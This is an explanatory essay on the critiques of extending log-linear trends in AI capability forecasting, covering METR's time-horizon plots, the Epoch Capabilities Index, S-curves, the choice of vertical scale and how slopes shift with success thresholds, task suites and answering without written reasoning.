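# Critiques of Straight-Line Extrapolation on Logarithmic Plots in AI Forecasting

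## What a straight line on a logarithmic plot says

Extending a trend is one of the most common ways to forecast artificial intelligence. A forecaster picks a quantity that has grown along with AI, such as the computing power used to train a model or the length of the tasks a model can finish. On a logarithmic scale, the points often fall close to a straight line, and the forecaster extends the line to predict a date. Much of the public argument over how soon AI systems will do the work of human experts relies on a handful of these plots.

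### The logarithmic axis

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the gap between 1 and 10 is as wide as the gap between 10 and 100. On an ordinary axis, the second gap would be ten times as wide, because equal distances represent equal differences. The height of each point on a logarithmic axis is the logarithm of its value, which is the power to which one raises a fixed base (usually 10, or e ≈ 2.718) to get that value.

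Two series start at 1. One doubles every year and the other gains 6 every year, and after five years they are nearly equal.

| Year | Doubling series | Its logarithm (base 10) | Adding series | Its logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 7 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.60 | 13 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.90 | 19 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.20 | 25 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.51 | 31 | 1.49 |

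On ordinary graph paper, the adding series is straight and the doubling series curves upward. On a logarithmic axis, the doubling series rises by 0.30 every year and forms a straight line, while the adding series rises steeply and then flattens. A straight line on a logarithmic plot therefore means growth by a constant percentage, which is exponential growth. Such a series is usually called a log-linear trend.

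In symbols, with y for the quantity and t for time in years, the line is

$$\log y = a + bt$$

where a is the height of the line at year zero and b is its slope. With natural logarithms (base e), each year multiplies y by e^b. The doubling time T is the time in which log y rises by ln 2, so bT = ln 2 and

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{b} \approx \frac{0.693}{b}$$

A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3-fold a year. If it doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold, because it doubles three times a year. After three years, the first quantity has grown about 35-fold and the second 512-fold.

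Forecasters also count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, each a factor of ten. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the growth of computing power for training leading language models as 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, which all describe the same slope.

### Training compute and benchmark scores

Three kinds of line are in dispute. The oldest plots training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez drew an early version at OpenAI in 2018, which showed compute doubling every 3.4 months. Epoch AI now maintains the series that most people cite, and attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending and a smaller part to better hardware. It also writes that the trends in computing power, cost and electricity "appear set to continue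 through 2030". Because compute is an input, a forecaster needs a second relation to predict what a model will be able to do. This is often a scaling law, a fitted formula relating a model's prediction error to its compute, size or data.

Benchmark scores measure results directly. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is the share it gets right. No score can pass 100%, and most benchmarks now reach their ceiling within months or a few years of publication, which makes any single one useless for a long trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by stitching many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and choose the values that best reproduce the known scores through the formula

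$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it; a much weaker model scores near zero and a much stronger one near 100%. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

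The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 150. The scale has no maximum.

Epoch plots the ECI on an ordinary axis, but a straight line on that plot is close to a log-linear trend in task length. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the length of task each model could complete (a straight line accounts for about 85% of the variation). When the ECI launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of task length. Ho and colleagues extended their own trend three years, to October 2028, and forecast that models would then complete tasks of 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called this forecast naive because it leaves out whatever drives the trend.

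### METR's time horizon

People now argue most about the third line, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Others, such as making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, take eight hours. A computer can score every answer.

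Human professionals with about five years' experience on average then made over 800 timed attempts at the tasks, taking 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times (an average taken on logarithms, so that one very slow attempt does not dominate). The researchers estimated a time for the 21 tasks that had no human time available.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and METR marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. Models pass less often as tasks get longer. To summarise the decline, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

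$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted for each model. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (h/t) raised to the power β. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 1. Its odds are then 4 to 1 on half-hour tasks, a success rate of 80%, and 1 to 4 on eight-hour tasks, a success rate of 20%. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The models that Kwa and colleagues measured were similar, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

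The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date and fit a straight line. This is the second use of a logarithm, after the one applied to task length within each model's curve. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles about every seven months, though Kwa and colleagues already suspected a faster pace since 2024.

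The date then follows from simple arithmetic. Their target was a working month, 167 hours, which is about 91 times o3's horizon, or 6.5 doublings. At seven months per doubling, reaching it takes nearly four years, until early 2029; at four months, it takes until mid-2027. Their central estimate was mid-2029, a little later than the seven-month calculation gives, because o3 was above the fitted line.

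A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the AI can work unattended. An AI is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the task, so "two hours" is closer to what a new hire or a freelancer would need than to what someone who knows the project would need.

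METR has had to lengthen the test as models outgrew it, and its successive task suites are named TH1, TH1.1 and TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its latest update in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

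Many people besides METR extend the line. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this remark and presents evidence of how widely the plot has spread among engineers, businesspeople and journalists.

### The S-curve

An exponential has no ceiling. Many things that grow do have one, and the usual description of their growth is the S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve:

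$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. The date t₀ is the inflection point, when the curve stops accelerating and begins to slow, and y is half of K. On ordinary axes the curve is S-shaped, with a long flat beginning, a steep middle and another flat stretch just under the ceiling.

On a logarithmic axis, the flat beginning of the S-curve becomes a straight ramp, which later bends over and levels off. The ramp is straight because, well before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters, and the formula reduces to an exponential with growth rate r. The growth rate at any moment is r(1 − y/K), so a quantity has lost 1% of its initial growth rate when it reaches 1% of its ceiling, 10% when it reaches 10%, and half at the inflection point.

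The same logistic function links scores to capability in the ECI and success to task length in METR's fit. In both, it describes how one model performs on easier and harder tests, which has no bearing on whether progress will level off over the years.

A trend can also bend upward from the line if growth is superexponential, meaning that the doubling time gets shorter.

### Where the habit comes from

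The practice developed around computer chips. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in the mid-1970s that manufacturers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months, and Moore's law became the best-known straight line in technology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned it into a general theory in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that the points curved upward even on a logarithmic axis. Before 1950 the doubling time was three years, and by the time he wrote it was one year. The machines used five successive technologies, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to chips. Kurzweil argued that each technology grows exponentially until it has exhausted its potential, and then another replaces it.

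In an email that Washington Monthly printed, Kurzweil wrote that one can validly extend a plot with a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, provided one has shown that the quantity measured will not level off. That is hard to show, and a straight line alone does not show it, because the early part of an S-curve is also straight on such a plot.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Accepting this, he wrote in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". He counted progress in orders of magnitude. He estimated that computing power for training was adding about half an order of magnitude a year and more efficient algorithms about another half, with further gains from giving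 models tools and letting them reason in steps. By his rough comparison, the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student in four years, so he expected another four years at that rate to bring a similar jump. He told readers to "trust the trendline", but allowed that developers were running out of internet text to train on and that progress would plateau without new techniques.

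### Two claims in one forecast

A forecast of this kind makes two claims. The first is that the line has been straight so far. Anyone with the data can test this, compare the fit of other curves and put a confidence interval on the slope. The second is that the line will stay straight until the date in question. Past data alone cannot establish this without a further premise, such as that whatever has been driving the growth will keep growing, or that trends of this sort usually last.

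Readers can easily mistake precision about the first claim for confidence in the second. Kwa and colleagues tested their forecast date for month-long tasks by randomly altering the data 10,000 times for each source of noise and measuring how far the date moved. It moved little, with an 80% interval about two years wide, but every rerun extended a straight line. They added that most of their uncertainty lay outside the calculation, in possible changes to the trend and in doubts about whether their tasks resemble real work.

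Critics dispute both claims. Some object to the vertical scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) denies that any existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that the same tenfold increase in task length can be a small step or a large one. Others object to the tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, for example, compares the extended lines with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. Others point to measurement error and to forecasters' freedom to choose the start date and the models. Critics of the second claim say that the data fit the early part of an S-curve as well as an exponential, that nothing guarantees a new technique when the present one stops producing gains, and that spending and computing power cannot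 keep growing at their recent pace. Some add that a trend without a known cause deserves little trust, and both camps cite the record of earlier forecasts.

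## How the choice of vertical scale makes a trend straight

Whether a trend looks straight depends on the vertical scale, and any series that keeps rising has some scale that makes it perfectly straight. That scale places each value at a height proportional to the date on which the series reached it. Because this method works for any rising series, the resulting line gives no information about the pace of progress. A straight line is evidence of regular growth only if there was some other reason to choose the scale. There is an obvious reason to plot the number of transistors on a chip, since anyone can count them. AI capability has no countable unit, so each scale in use depends on decisions about how to turn test results into a number.

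### Percentage scores

A benchmark score, the simplest measure, cannot stay on a straight line for long on either a linear or a logarithmic axis, because it cannot exceed 100%. A score that rises 20 points a year reaches that limit within five years, and a score of 60% cannot double, as a rising straight line on a logarithmic axis would eventually require. Scores therefore flatten near the top even when the models keep improving at the same pace.

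Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, equal steps in capability produce smaller and smaller gains as a benchmark score approaches 100%. If one step takes models from 50% to 73%, the next three take them to 88%, 95% and 98%, so the gains shrink from 23 points to 15, then 7, then 3. Anyone who saw only the scores would think progress was stalling. Models can also improve a great deal near 0% while still failing almost everything. Epoch AI warns that near 0% and 100%, a wide range of capabilities produces almost the same score.

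Statisticians often remove this ceiling by plotting the odds of success, which have no upper limit, instead of the percentage. In the example above, each equal step multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line while the percentage follows a curve. The time horizon also removes the ceiling, but by converting scores into human working time.

### From scores to hours

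Users of the forum LessWrong argued at length about this conversion in December 2025, under a post called *How to game the METR plot*. One commenter pointed out that three leading models of that year had completed about 66%, 70% and 75% of METR's tasks. METR's horizons for the same models look very different. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) had relayed two of those horizons to the forum that summer.

| Model | Share of tasks completed | Odds of success | 50% time horizon |
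|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66% | 1.9 to 1 | 1 h 32 min |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 3.0 to 1 | 4 h 49 min |

From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the score rises by about a seventh, the odds by about half, and the horizon by a factor of 3.1. (Kwa and colleagues put o3's horizon at 110 minutes, which would make the factor 2.6, and the figure for Opus 4.5 has a very wide margin of error.) The commenter remarked that if METR had plotted the plain scores, sceptics could have said that a year of soaring investment had raised the score by about ten points.

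The post itself went further and concluded that the trend follows "almost tautologically" from METR's decision to fit a logistic curve. Its author took only each model's overall score and the list of task lengths, gave every model the same slope (β = 0.7), and recovered the straight line without knowing which tasks any model had passed.

A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that the logistic curve did not cause the exponential trend. When the employee fitted crude straight lines to each model's results instead, the horizons still grew exponentially. Another commenter found a similar trend using a local regression, which assumes no overall shape. The employee attributed the exponential growth to the lengths of METR's tasks, which are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and to the models' raw scores on those tasks, which have risen at a roughly constant rate.

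The arithmetic is easy to follow on an idealised suite. A research note from METR (2026) gives the range of its tasks as one second to more than 20 hours. Between one second and 20 hours there are about 16 doublings, so if task lengths are spread evenly in logarithms, each doubling contains about 6% of the tasks. Now imagine a model that passes every task shorter than its horizon and fails every longer one. (Real models fail some short tasks and pass some long ones, but on a symmetric curve these roughly cancel.) With S for the score, as a fraction, and h for the horizon,

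$$S \approx \frac{\log(h/t_{\min})}{\log(t_{\max}/t_{\min})}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h \approx t_{\min}\left(\frac{t_{\max}}{t_{\min}}\right)^{S}$$

where t_min and t_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest tasks. The score sits in the exponent, and if it rises by a constant number of points a year, the horizon grows by a constant percentage. The nine points between o3 and Opus 4.5 would multiply the horizon by 2.7 on this suite, not far from the measured 3.1.

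Spacing the tasks this way does not by itself make the horizons grow exponentially. If METR had instead spaced the lengths evenly in minutes, from zero to 20 hours, then by the same reasoning o3 would have scored about 8%, GPT-5 11% and Opus 4.5 24%. The scores would triple from o3 to Opus 4.5, as the horizons do, but the horizons would not change. The percentages depend on how many tasks of each length the designers included, whereas the horizon does not, as long as longer tasks are harder for AIs. Converting scores to horizons also does not guarantee a straight line over time. If models had gone a year without solving more tasks, the plot would have been flat for that year. As one participant in the LessWrong thread put it, the result depends on when a new model solves an additional task.

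The same participant thought the real question was whether the logarithm of human time is a natural way to measure what models can do. Someone else in the thread reran METR's regression of average success on the logarithm of task length without the very short tasks. Success fell by 7.6 percentage points for each doubling of length, compared with 7.2 with all tasks included, but the share of the variation that length explained dropped from 83% to 51%. A METR researcher correctly answered that any correlation weakens over a narrower range. Still, among the tasks that matter for recent models, length leaves about half of the variation in difficulty unexplained.

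### What a tenfold increase is worth

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, measured the relation between length and difficulty directly. They reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks of TH1.1, which belong to 79 families of similar tasks. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. As their baseline they took a version in which all AIs share one slope, because METR had found that this version predicts unseen results best. With p for the chance that AI number j completes a task of length t, it reads

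$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta \log_2 t$$

where α_j is the AI's ability. Nguyen and Fithian then replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces. The curve may never fall as tasks get longer, but its shape is otherwise flexible. METR had already tried splines, with a separate one for each AI, and they did not beat the baseline. Nguyen and Fithian made all the AIs share a single curve, so f can serve as a general conversion from human time to difficulty for AIs.

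Their second model uses item-response theory, the branch of statistics that jointly estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of candidates. Each task has its own difficulty, which may be above or below what its length suggests, and tasks in the same family can deviate together. The model also accounts for how repeated attempts by one AI at the same task tend to have the same outcome. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

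To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on task families they had left out of the fit. Both their models beat the baseline on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these horizons moved outside METR's confidence intervals.

The fitted curve of difficulty against task length is close to a straight line over most of the range, as METR assumes, but nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder for AIs than tasks that take two minutes, so a small gain in ability was enough to raise an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. The next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, covers the same distance on METR's plot but takes a much larger gain. An AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success at every task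 length, although the plot shows nearly two doublings between them.

Nguyen and Fithian explicitly do not dispute the exponential growth. They point out that the statistical model does not use release dates, so the growth over time is "entirely empirical". This also answers most of the charge of tautology, because a scale built without dates cannot have been designed to make the trend over time straight.

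When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities α_j from their second model, rescaled to minutes, the points matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and much more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's plot may therefore be an excellent record of ability on these tasks, with labels in hours that are only approximately right. This hardly matters for the past, but a forecaster who extends the line to month-long tasks needs to know how difficulty grows with length beyond 30 hours, where TH1.1 has no tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relation stays straight there. If it has another flat stretch, models would reach month-long tasks sooner than the line implies, and if it has a steep one, later. Kinniment and colleagues extended the range a month after this analysis, and Newsroom America reports that they still found an exponential trajectory.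 But the human times for the added long tasks are estimates, so the labels on that part of the axis are even less reliable.

### Whether capability has natural units

A more radical objection is that no vertical scale is adequate. Gregory Lewis developed this objection in August 2026 as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought. He starts by distinguishing scales that only rank things from scales with intervals of constant size. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, so it is meaningful to say that a kettle is heating faster than before. Saying that one thing is twice as hot as another also requires a true zero, as on the Kelvin scale. Likewise, saying that AI progress is accelerating requires constant intervals, and saying that one model is twice as capable as another also requires a true zero.

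Lewis argues that existing tests only rank ability. A pupil who answers six questions out of ten correctly is probably better at mathematics than one who answers four, but nobody would infer that the first is 50% better. Working out the size of the difference requires knowing how scores relate to the skill being tested, and how that skill relates to what one wants to measure. If either relationship is imprecise, the scores preserve the order but distort the size of the differences. Game ratings such as Elo in chess have a real unit, the odds of beating an opponent, but that unit does not apply to tasks without opponents. The prediction error in scaling laws also has a real unit, but how it relates to other abilities is as unclear as how a person's reaction time relates to intelligence.

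The time horizon is measured in minutes, which are a real unit, but capability may not rise in proportion to them. METR's later TH1.1 measurements put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would exceed all progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis thinks is absurd. But any quantity that more than doubles, such as the number of transistors on a chip, gains more in that step than in all its previous history. The example therefore counts against equating the horizon with capability, which METR does not do either, but it does not undermine the series of horizons.

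Lewis also offers an explanation for the exponential trend. The time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially as the task gets harder relative to that person's ability. Psychologists who study test-taking commonly model completion times this way, with differences in ability acting as multipliers. On this view, a steady rise in AI capability appears as exponential growth in hours, and taking the logarithm just recovers the steady rise. It would also mean that a task's length depends on who does it. METR's staff were about ten times faster than outside contractors at tasks drawn from METR's own code, so a task rated at two hours based on contractors' times could have been rated at twelve minutes based on staff times.

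The ECI and METR's time horizon have both risen faster since 2024, but this agreement may not show that progress has sped up. Lewis suspects that both accelerations are an artefact of a shift toward tasks with many steps. Roughly the shortest quarter of METR's tasks are single actions that take seconds, while the longer ones require many actions in sequence, which magnifies small differences in reliability. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes it 61% of the time. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once models had moved past the short tasks. The ECI may have risen faster for a similar reason, because many of the benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onward test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that these benchmarks separate strong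 models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do.

An oddity in METR's data fits this account. When METR's research note altered the results so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Because a single slope is fitted to both short and long tasks, failures on easy tasks flatten it and push the 50% point toward longer tasks. Lewis does not regard the argument as conclusive. Epoch AI links the faster progress to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, but cautions that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have seen the same speed-up. These explanations are compatible, and two indices built largely from coding and mathematics provide little evidence for choosing between them.

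### Whether steady ECI gains are linear or exponential

The same progress looks linear on the ECI plot and exponential on METR's, and both can be right. In an invented example, a series of models gains 10 ECI points a year and takes a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. The models' time horizon is two hours at an ECI of 150 and doubles with every 5 additional points, roughly as it did when the index launched.

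| Year | ECI | Benchmark score | Odds of a correct answer | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 12% | 0.14 | 7.5 min |
| 1 | 140 | 27% | 0.37 | 30 min |
| 2 | 150 | 50% | 1.0 | 2 h |
| 3 | 160 | 73% | 2.7 | 8 h |
| 4 | 170 | 88% | 7.4 | 32 h |

The ECI rises linearly, the score follows an S-curve, and the odds and the horizon grow exponentially. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* converts the index to a horizon by fitting the logarithm of the horizon as a linear function of the index. Whether a constant yearly gain is linear or exponential progress depends on which quantity is measured.

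Epoch AI writes that, in theory, a gain of ten ECI points should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, though other things people care about need not be linear in the index. This equality comes from the logistic function in the ECI formula. Under that function, moving from 27% to 50% on any benchmark is assumed to take as much extra capability as moving from 50% to 73%. Other S-shaped functions would fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Lewis replaced each model's ECI with its rank among all models, which discards the distances between models, and the two correlated at about 0.97. If ranks give nearly the same results, those results are poor evidence that the distances are right.

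This now matters in practice because companies and evaluators use rates of progress as warning signs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that applies when overall capabilities progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found an acceleration of roughly that size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate and says Anthropic's progress on the ECI had about doubled.

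"Twice as fast" is meaningful only if the intervals on the scale are. The claim holds up better than Lewis's argument might suggest, because doubling the rate of ECI gain also halves the horizon's doubling time, as long as the two scales remain linked as they are now. On a scale that curves relative to both, the factor could be larger or smaller than two. Davidson (2026) reports in *Updates from METR report* that a moderate rise in the ECI had brought a large increase in the amount of research labour that AI supplies. The effects of AI can therefore grow much faster than the index, even when the index rises steadily.

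### Human time as a unit in its own right

Defenders of the time horizon can accept most of this criticism and keep using the plot. Employers buy labour by the hour, so the length of a job matters to them however it relates to difficulty. Even *How to game the METR plot* calls the horizon a more meaningful measure than accuracy, because it bears directly on automation. A forecast that AIs will complete month-long software tasks by some date also needs no theory of intelligence, since people can test it by giving AIs such tasks when the date arrives. An uneven relation between length and difficulty is a reason to expect the growth rate to change, but it doesn't affect what the forecast means.

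METR counts only hours of coherent work that people could not easily divide among themselves, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems remain one-hour tasks, however many weeks of wages they would cost. A longer horizon therefore means that an AI can take on a wider range of jobs, but it does not measure how much work the AI can do.

A METR researcher in the LessWrong thread also defended the logarithmic scale, arguing that larger tasks consist of smaller ones (buying groceries means driving to the shop, shopping and driving back), so each step up in complexity multiplies the time required. The researcher did not expect a doubled horizon to feel like doubled capability. On work much longer than the horizon, a user would step in half as often, but each intervention would take longer because there would be more unfamiliar code to understand and the failures would be more complicated. The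 researcher guessed that each doubling speeds up such work by a factor of about 1.2. At that rate, an eightfold increase in the horizon would make the user about 1.7 times as fast.

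## How the slope changes with the tasks measured

The slope of a time-horizon line depends on the tasks measured, the success rate that counts as completing them, and how the model is allowed to work. A forecast that extends one of these lines therefore depends on the same choices.

Changing the tasks affects the results even within software. When METR (2026) moved from TH1 to TH1.1, it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The models' horizons changed, which METR attributed mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random noise.

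Other analysts have kept METR's method but changed the success threshold or the conditions under which models are tested. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a reanalysis from early 2026, replaces the fixed success rate with the rate METR's human testers achieved. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 study from the safety organisation Redwood Research, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested models that had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

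| Tasks | Success required | Models | Doubling time | Growth in three years at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | 50% | GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 6.8 months | 39-fold |
| METR's software tasks | same as METR's human testers | GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.9 months | about 500,000-fold |
| METR's software tasks | 50% | o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 only | about 3 months | about 4,000-fold |
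| METR's software tasks | 80% | o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 only | about 6 months | about 64-fold |
| 43 benchmarks, no written reasoning | 50% | GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 | 12.3 months | 8-fold |
| Fastest-improving subject area in those benchmarks | 50% | GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 | 8.1 months | 22-fold |
| Slowest-improving subject area in those benchmarks | 50% | GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 | 12.7 months | 7-fold |

The rows for o3 and Opus 4.6 join only two points, and METR changed its task suite between the two measurements. The rows are useful for comparing 50% with 80% reliability over the same ten months, but they are too crude to estimate the trend.

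### Requiring 80% success

If the ratio between models' 50% and 80% horizons never changed, the two lines would be parallel on a logarithmic plot, and a forecaster who wanted more reliability would get a later date from the same slope. In METR's formula, success of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so

$$h_{80} = h_{50} \times 4^{-1/\beta}$$

The ratio depends only on β, the steepness of the model's curve. When β falls from one generation of models to the next, the 80% line rises more slowly than the 50% line.

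In 2025, the 50% horizon grew faster than the 80% horizon. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo noted at the time. Claude Opus 4.5 more than doubled GPT-5's 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about 27 minutes. Its 50% horizon was almost 11 times as long as its 80% horizon, compared with four to six times for the models that Kwa and colleagues measured. In February 2026, METR's first figures for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. By those figures, the 50% horizon had grown more than ninefold since o3, and the 80% horizon about threefold.

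Failures on very short tasks probably cause part of this divergence by flattening the fitted curve. A flatter curve raises the 50% horizon and tends to lower the 80% horizon, so over this period the 50% line may be too steep and the 80% line too shallow.

### Answering without written reasoning

Ward and colleagues used special prompts and strict output format limits to stop models from writing out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. They tested 14 models on questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related reasoning. Human times came from existing data, small trials or, where neither was available, estimates by Claude Opus 4.7.

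GPT-5.5, the best model, had a 50% horizon of about three minutes. The horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019, about half as fast as the 182-day doubling time that Ward and colleagues cite for METR's tasks. However, the 95% confidence interval is 167 to 691 days, so this result alone does not rule out the same slope as for METR's tasks.

A second measure gives stronger evidence of a difference. It replaces human time with the fewest tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) that the reasoning model o3-mini used in a correct solution to each question, out of eight attempts. On that scale, the horizon doubled every 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571 days. The interval doesn't account for error in the token counts, and the analysis excludes questions that o3-mini never solved.

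Ward and colleagues found that the two trends separated after GPT-4, and they attribute most later gains on METR's tasks to written reasoning. METR's slope therefore describes models that can reason at length in writing, not how much planning a model could do without leaving a trace that people can read. Ward and colleagues extend their own line, which tracks models without written reasoning, to about 7 minutes in 2028 and 25 minutes in 2030. With METR's 182-day doubling, 7 minutes in 2028 would become nearly two hours by 2030. They describe their measurements as a lower bound, because models trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when forced to answer at once.

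### Comparing AIs with people at each length

People also fail more often on longer tasks. METR's human testers had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes on METR's tasks, shorter than GPT-5's. On the curve fitted to their results, people would complete about 3% of month-long tasks, so a forecaster who waits for AIs to complete half of them is setting a standard far above the human performance METR measured. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different target, the longest task at which an AI is still at least as reliable as the testers.

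On a plot of success against task length, this is where the AI's curve crosses the human curve. If b is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall with each doubling of length, h is the 50% horizon, and H marks the human values, the curves cross at a length t* given by

$$\log_2 t^* = \frac{b\log_2 h - b_H\log_2 h_H}{b - b_H}$$

AIs have usually done better than the testers on short tasks and lost that advantage on longer ones, because their success rates fall faster with task length. The AI and tester curves crossed at a task length of 4.5 hours for GPT-5 and a little over 7 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. For Claude Opus 4.5, they crossed at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years.

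The estimate for Opus 4.5 is huge because the formula divides by the difference between the model's slope and the human slope, which is only 0.02. The human slope was 0.38, compared with 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With these rounded slopes, the formula gives about 240 billion minutes for Opus 4.5. If its slope had been 0.42, the result would have been about 8 million minutes. Both curves are close to zero at such lengths, and the post includes a warning against reading much into the figure.

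The choice of human baseline matters as much. METR has said that its testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks. They complete 22% of 16-hour tasks on the fitted curve, so the post also includes hypothetical testers with higher success rates.

| Human success on 16-hour tasks | Crossing point, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Crossing point, Claude Opus 4.5 | Projected date for AIs to exceed people at every length |
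|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (from METR's data) | 440 minutes | 444 billion minutes | 2 September 2026 |
| 50% (assumed) | 39.4 minutes | 35.9 minutes | 28 December 2026 |
| 80% (assumed) | not given | not given | 16 April 2027 |

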